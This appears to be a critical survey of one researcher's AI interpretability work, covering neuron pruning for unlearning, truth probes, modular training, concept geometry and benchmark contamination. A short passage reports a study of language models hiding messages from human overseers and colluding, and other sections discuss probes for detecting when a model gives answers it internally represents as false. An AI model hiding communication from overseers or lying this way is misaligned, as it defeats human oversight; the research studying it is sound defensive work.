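A steering vector works only while someone applies it. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove abilities permanently by deleting the neurons (the network's individual units) that support them. This is a form of machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose particular knowledge or skills.

Their method, selective pruning, uses a "forget" set with examples of the unwanted ability and a "retain" set with examples of everything else. Most neurons are close to zero most of the time, so they measured a neuron's importance on a dataset by its average distance from zero. They then divided its importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set to get a score. If the forget set is code, a neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text gets a score of 6, and one that averages 0.5 on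 both gets a score of 1. The program deletes the highest-scoring 2%, recalculates the scores and repeats. Recalculating matters because other neurons sometimes take on the functions of deleted ones.

In the largest version of Meta's OPT model that they tested, with 6.7 billion weights, pruning cut accuracy on code by 80% and accuracy on other text by 20%. Lighter pruning cut accuracy on code by about 35% and on other text by 5%. When steering cut Llama 2's accuracy on other text by 20%, it cut accuracy on code by only 40%. This comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but van der Weij and colleagues also judged pruning substantially more effective.

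How cleanly an ability could be removed depended on the model and the task. Coding was easier to separate from general text than Python was from other code. In the OPT models, deleting neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, was much more selective than deleting neurons in the attention layers, which move information between positions. In the Pythia models, both methods were about equally selective. Pythia's developers had not used dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, and the researchers suggested that dropout makes neurons specialise. They had expected it to spread each ability over more neurons. If dropout does make neurons specialise, developers could train networks to be more modular, with groups of units that interact little with one another and so are easier to remove.

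Pochinkov and Schoots also used pruning to reduce toxic language. In GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic outputs fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2 7B, the toxic share fell from 1.5% to zero, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

The method works only for abilities that a dataset captures neatly. Code is easy to collect, but examples of manipulation, an ability the authors hoped to remove eventually, are not. They also suggested that pruning is more likely to erase an ability than to hide it, but did not test how quickly a pruned model relearns, because retraining was too expensive. That test matters more now that *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) has found that information often remains in a model's internal representations after unlearning seems to have removed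 it. But Feng, Xu and colleagues warned in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some such tests themselves teach the model a good deal of new information, so a model that quickly recovers a skill may have learned it again rather than retained it.

A related forum post, *Machine Unlearning Evaluations as Interpretability Benchmarks* (2023), which appears under Schoots's account on the Alignment Forum, proposed using unlearning to test interpretability claims. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often claim that certain parts of a network carry out a task, but have few standard ways to check. The post suggested deleting those parts and scoring the result as unlearning. If the claim is right, performance on the task should collapse and performance on everything else should hold up. The post also reviewed existing unlearning measures and recommended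 those that need little computation, such as comparing accuracy on the task data and on other data, over those that require training a new model from scratch.

This test is useful because it can expose wrong explanations that look convincing. But a correct explanation could also fail if other neurons take over after the deletion. A commenter also worried that deleting ordinary examples is too easy, and that methods which pass may still fail on examples chosen to make them fail.

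### LASR Labs and its predecessor

Like the first AI Safety Camp, AI Safety Hub Labs used small teams, but it gave each one a supervisor. According to AI Safety Hub, teams of three to five people worked full-time or part-time for 12 weeks in summer 2023 towards a paper suitable for a machine learning conference or workshop. The programme could not afford to pay them. It ran five projects that summer, and Schoots supervised one.

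The programme later became LASR Labs, short for London AI Safety Research Labs. It now lasts 13 weeks, full-time and in person, and offered participants in its summer 2026 round a stipend of £11,000. Participants spend the first week assessing possible projects and stating their preferences, and the organisers then form teams of three or four. Each team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper, supervised by an experienced researcher. The organisers report that 90% of earlier participants went on to work in AI safety or security, though some would surely have done so anyway.

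### Looking for truth inside a model

Schoots's 2023 team was Ian Fan, Hugo Fry, Seamus Fallows and Jamie Wright. They studied Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from 2022 for finding out whether a model internally represents a statement as true, whatever it outputs. If it worked, people could use it to detect when a model internally represents the right answer but gives a wrong one.

The method starts with pairs of opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." It records the model's activations for each and rescales the "yes" and "no" groups separately, so that the last word alone does not give the answer away. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. Instead, training minimises the sum of two penalties, where p is the probe's output for "yes" and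 q its output for "no":

- **Consistency: (1 − p − q)².** A statement and its opposite cannot both be true or both be false, so p and q should add up to 1.
- **Confidence: the square of the smaller of p and q.** Without this, the probe could satisfy the first condition by answering 0.5 to everything.

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so the probe gets a lower penalty for the more confident outputs.

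In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) corrected two misunderstandings. First, the final answer depends only on the difference between the two activations in a pair, so true and false statements do not need to form separate clusters. Second, the outputs are not reliable probabilities. On one dataset, they looked much more confident for one part of a model where the probe was right 52% of the time than for another part where it was right 98% of the time.

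The team then examined what the two penalties reward and proposed a simpler loss (the quantity that training minimises). It favours directions along which the two members of a pair lie far apart with their midpoint near zero. For a single pair at positions a and b, the loss is (λ − 1)(a − b)² + λ(a + b)², where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a pair at 3 and −3 has a loss of −18 and a pair at 5 and 3 has a loss of 30, so training favours the first.

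The table gives averages over five datasets and four sets of activations from three models. Similarity measures how closely a probe's direction matches the directions found by Contrast-Consistent Search, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Contrast-Consistent Search itself scores below 1 because it finds a somewhat different direction on each run.

| Probe | Accuracy | Similarity |
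|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 63.9% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 71.1% | 0.78 |
| New loss, λ chosen for similarity | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| New loss, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| Direction in which the pairs differ most | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Trained on correct answers | 86.7% | 0.36 |

The new loss seems to capture much of what the original method is designed to find. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the team used correct answers to choose λ, which gives up the method's main advantage. Contrast-Consistent Search also beats random probes by only about seven points. The random probes reach 64% partly because the evaluation counts whichever end of each direction gives more right answers as "yes". Fry and colleagues presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023.

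Schoots and the team also published a forum post, *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting* (2023), on what happens when a prompt pushes the model into wrong answers. They put the question "What is the incorrect answer?" before the original question, or mentioned one of the possible answers in advance. The best result came from UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. With the "incorrect answer" question in front, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 27%, but the probe's fell only from 81% to 80%. The probe disagreed with the model on 70% of these questions and was right in 86% of those cases. On unaltered questions, it disagreed 24% of the time and was right in about half of those cases.

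Results on other models were less encouraging. On DeBERTa, every method fell below 31% when the team mentioned the wrong answer first. Even UnifiedQA was following an instruction to give wrong answers, which may look quite different inside a network from an attempt to deceive.

A month later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), mostly from Google DeepMind, raised a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that features other than knowledge can satisfy the consistency condition just as well. For instance, a probe could track whether a statement gives the answer that a person in the text would give, since this is also true of one statement in the pair and false of the other. In their experiments, the method seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent. Researchers have nevertheless kept building on it. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal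 adapted it in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* to test whether a model's representations of harmful and safe statements stay consistent when the statements are reversed.

Truth probes, including those trained on correct answers, have worked well within their own domain but unreliably outside it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that they generally fail to transfer between tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B were nearly perfect on the kind of data they were trained on, but missed sycophantic lies and lies told where the model was expected to lie. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) showed that probes on a model's early layers can swap true and false when a statement contains "not", though accuracy recovers in the middle layers. *Investigating Linear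 Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes on medical questions coped with changes in style, but not with negation or a different set of exam questions.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that, despite these failures, the information can remain in the activations while the probe picks up something else. If the true answer and the answer the model was supposed to give always match in the training data, a probe cannot distinguish them. That makes UnifiedQA's result more interesting, because the probe still followed the truth when the two answers differed, but several other models did worse.

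### The 2024 team

In 2024 Schoots and Cope supervised a LASR Labs team of Yohan Mathew, Ollie Matthews, Robert McCarthy and Joan Velja. The team studied hidden communication between language models, in which messages that look ordinary to a human overseer carry concealed information. They found that such communication can arise without anyone asking for it, and that standard countermeasures do not fully prevent it. Their paper, *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025), which Christian Schroeder de Witt also co-authored, appeared in the proceedings of IJCNLP-AACL 2025, a conference on natural language processing.

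## Research at Oxford, 2024 to 2026

Schoots went to Oxford on a 2024 postdoctoral fellowship from the Future of Life Institute. Her adviser is Alessandro Abate, who leads the OXCAV group on control and verification. According to the institute's biography, she focuses on using the science of deep learning to control models before and during training. She is also interested in preventing AI agents from colluding or sending each other hidden messages, a problem her 2024 LASR Labs team studied. Another of her interests is finding out when different representations of a model are equivalent, as in her doctoral papers on ReLU networks.

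In her undated MATS profile, Schoots says she hopes eventually to discover "natural laws that make highly specific predictions" and hold across many settings, and is meanwhile pursuing various projects that caught her interest. MATS lists her as a mentor but doesn't specify a cohort. Satvik Golechha, her co-author on several of the works below, was a MATS scholar when they began. The latest dated evidence of her position is a 2026 paper that gives her affiliation as Oxford.

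Most of Schoots's Oxford work is in mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, argues that researchers must solve many problems before the field delivers most of its scientific and practical benefits. These include improving concepts and methods, working out how to use those methods for specific goals, and answering social and political questions about the work. ML Anthology's *Schoots, Nandi* lists her 17th of the review's 29 authors, so the paper is weak evidence of her individual views.

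### Training networks to be modular

A neural network would be easier to understand if people could split it into modules and study them one at a time, but this works only if the modules hardly affect one another. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treated a network as a web of units and searched for groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) adapted this method in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* and found that an ordinary image network splits poorly into such groups. Even with only two groups, about 60% of the connection strength lay inside them, compared with 50% for a random split.

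They therefore changed the training to reward modularity. A longer follow-up by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, improved the measure and tested more models. It defines the clusterability of a layer as

C = (sum of squared weights inside modules) ÷ (sum of all squared weights)

Training then minimises the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets how much modularity counts. Suppose a layer has two modules with one input and one output each. If the weights inside the modules are 3 and 2, and the weights between them are 1 and −1, C is 13/15, or 0.87. The 2024 formula did not square the weights, so the 1 and −1 would cancel and the layer would score a perfect 1 despite the connections between its modules.

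Choosing the modules carefully brought no lasting benefit, so in 2025 the researchers assigned the units to four equal modules and let the networks adapt during training. Small networks lost little performance when they became modular. The image networks in the 2024 paper reached a clusterability of 0.99 and performed about as well as before. A one-layer network built like a language model and trained to add numbers and take the remainder became completely modular and still solved the task.

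The researchers tested whether modules specialise in two ways. They switched off all modules but one to see whether that module was sufficient for a task, and switched off only that module to see whether it was necessary. In a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, one module was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. The 2024 paper presented results like this as a benefit of modular training. The 2025 paper added a comparison with an ordinary network, which the 2024 paper lacked, and found that groups of units in the ordinary network specialised too.

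Experiments on language models provided no clearer support. When the researchers trained Gemma on chemistry questions, neither the modular nor the ordinary version specialised, and the modular one performed worse. In GPT-2, a single module of the modular model failed on 80% of samples, more than in the ordinary model. When single modules did succeed, usually only one or two of the four could, whereas in the ordinary model three or four often could. This suggests some specialisation, but not by any recognisable topic.

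Golechha and colleagues concluded that the modules did not bring the interpretability benefits they had expected, and suggested that they may have been looking at the wrong level of detail. Golechha withdrew the first paper from its preprint server in July 2025, the same month the final version of the second paper came out. The preprint record does not include a reason for the withdrawal.

One benefit, smaller circuits, seemed to survive. A circuit is what remains of a network after a program removes every connection a given task does not need. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more weights on average than those in the modular one. On handwritten digits, the difference averages about 38% across the 2024 paper's figures.

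Golechha and colleagues argued that the circuits had really reorganised, because training penalised only 1,024 connections between modules, or 0.4% of the network's 271,424 weights. But the circuits themselves make up at most about 1% of the network, so losing 1,024 connections could explain much of the difference. The count also looks too low, because the 2024 paper describes a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, and therefore 4,096 connections. With four equal modules, 1,024 of these lie inside modules and 3,072 between them.

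The paper also argues that modular ReLU networks divide their inputs into far fewer regions, which would make them simpler. This appears to be a mistake, because the calculation adds the numbers of on-off patterns in separate modules when it should multiply them. For example, three independent modules with two patterns each have eight joint patterns, not six.

### Testing a claim about the geometry of concepts

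In 2024, Schoots and Golechha also worked on two forum posts that questioned a prominent interpretability result from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. An early version of the paper won first prize at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The published version (Park and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and Llama 3 models.

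A language model has a vector for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and predicts the next token by comparing these vectors with its final activations. Park and colleagues first rescaled the token vectors so that they spread out equally in every direction. They then calculated a vector for each concept from the tokens that belong to it, and reported two patterns:

- **Hierarchies form right angles.** The step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the "animal" vector. Intuitively, a model can make a text more specifically about mammals without making it more or less about animals.
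- **Categories form simplices.** A simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions, and categories such as mammals, birds and fish sit at its corners.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024) reran the published code on two new sets of words, one of emotions and one of five categories of random words. If the patterns reflect meaning, the random words should not show them, and opposites such as joy and sadness should point in roughly opposite directions. But the random categories also formed right angles and simplices, and joy and sadness looked perpendicular.

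The post's explanation was that almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between them has a variance of 1/n in n dimensions. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the angle between a random pair typically differs from 90 degrees by little more than one degree.

This explains why random categories form simplices, but it cannot fully explain the hierarchies. If "animal" and "mammal" were unrelated vectors of equal length, the step from one to the other would be at 135 degrees to "animal", not 90 degrees. One of the challenged paper's authors gave a better explanation of the random result in the comments. The words for mammals are also words for animals, and this overlap alone produces right angles, even when the vectors are shuffled so that a "parent" category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "France". When the paper's authors removed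 the overlap by estimating each concept from separate data, only the real concepts kept their right angles.

The same author pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimate of joy. When one was used, the two vectors were about 77 degrees apart. The practical worry remains after this correction, because adding "joy" to such a model would still not subtract "sadness". The author's side argued that the two words need not be opposites, since some contexts make both more likely. The critics remained concerned about what this meant for steering.

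The second post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, added proofs and further tests, and Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. Its abstract calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". This seems too strong for hierarchies, given the test with separate data. But the posts were right that the original experiments lacked adequate controls, and the challenged paper's authors agreed and added them.

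Later work supports a middle position. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found that the hierarchical structure is real and robust, but can arise from which words appear near one another in text, without exact right angles. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) noted that the original method is also limited to single-token concepts, so it cannot place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player".

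### Punctuation as a store of information

In 2025 Schoots worked on another interpretability study, hosted by AI Safety Camp, which she had helped to start. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) asked whether models gather information about a sentence at its punctuation marks. They trained three small models to answer true, false or unknown to short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" All three reached at least 93% accuracy.

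The researchers then set selected activations to zero at one layer at a time. The full stops and question mark are necessary at a layer if accuracy collapses when the researchers zero only those tokens, and sufficient if accuracy stays high when they zero everything else.

| Model | Size | Layers where punctuation is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million weights | 5 of 12 |
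| DeepSeek | 1.3 billion | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | None |

In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers, but erasing it there did little harm, so the other tokens evidently carried the same information. In GPT-2, full stops mattered in the early layers and the question mark in the last five. Schoots and co-authors suggested that information passes from the full stops to the question mark around the seventh layer.

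The GPT-2 result may be less surprising than it seems, because models of this kind normally compute their answer at the last token of the prompt, which here is the question mark. The question mark would then have to be necessary and sufficient by the final layer, whatever role punctuation plays in general. The earlier full stops are better evidence of that role. When the researchers replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from another prompt, GPT-2 and DeepSeek often answered according to the other prompt's first sentence. This happened most often when the replacement was at the fourth layer. Replacing the activation hardly changed Gemma's answers.

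Chauhan and colleagues thought the models might differ because Gemma learned from a larger model, or because they can read texts of different lengths. The second explanation depends on Gemma having the longest limit, but the paper lists limits of 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. With only three models that differ in many other ways, the experiment cannot identify the cause.

A further test replaced single words inside logical rules. In "if" statements, the replacement affected GPT-2's answer about half the time in the first layer but only about 5% of the time from the sixth layer on. In "all" statements, answers matched the replacement at least 40% of the time at every layer in all three models. The authors took this to mean that models keep using the word in later layers. But changing an earlier word in the last layer normally can't affect the answer, so part of that 40% probably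 has nothing to do with the replacement.

### Hidden duplicates in benchmarks

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines whether benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, overstate that ability because the training data already contains similar problems. Schoots supervised the paper jointly with Gavin Leech, her co-author on inductive logic programming, and led the design of the experiments. In it she returned to a question from her doctorate, how well models handle problems unlike those they were trained on.

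Developers usually remove exact or near-exact copies of test questions from their training data. The paper is about semantic duplicates, which are training examples that share a test item's method or logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one test item asked for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same thing. The authors call training on such examples soft contamination.

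The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They used 1% of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes. A program converted each text into a vector that reflects its meaning and found the training examples closest to each test item. A language model then judged which were true duplicates. On a sample that the researchers labelled themselves, the language model missed up to 30% of some types of duplicate and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of other pairs, so the totals are probably too low.

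They found duplicates for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for all of those in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The MBPP figure is not very surprising, since almost any large collection of code includes functions for such basic tasks. Standard filters missed most of the duplicates because they mostly look for matching strings of text. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters combined removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

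To measure the effect, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They called an improvement shallow if accuracy rose on the unseen half but not on a related benchmark used as a control. The table shows accuracy in percent. MuSR tests reasoning about stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. For these two, the table shows results for the type of semantic duplicate that gave the highest, or nearly the highest, accuracy on the seen half.

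| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates: seen / unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen half | Control before → after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Only the MuSR results clearly fit the idea that training on semantic duplicates leads to shallow generalisation. On ZebraLogic, the duplicates barely helped, and one type lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Olmo 3 had also been trained on exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic test, an error its developers have since fixed. On MBPP, the improvement carried over to HumanEval, a related programming benchmark, which suggests that the model learned something more general. Training on texts that were merely similar to the test items did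 not produce comparable gains on any of the three benchmarks.

A second experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. In the MBPP search, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were true duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 examples overall. The researchers therefore trained models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR items. These models were more accurate on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

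These gains show that a few duplicates per item can matter, but calling the rate natural is hard to justify, because it comes from simple Python exercises and the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The experiment also duplicated all 125 items at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the score of the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

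Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledged that the controls are another weakness. TrueDetective, the set of detective puzzles used as the control for MuSR, was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%. A model that can barely do a test may show no improvement on it even if its reasoning has improved. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

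The authors warned against using their results to dismiss what language models can do. They claimed that benchmark gains mix general improvement with shallow generalisation, not that the gains are illusory. They recommended that developers report every benchmark score next to a control score from the same field, using a control on which the model already scores well above chance.
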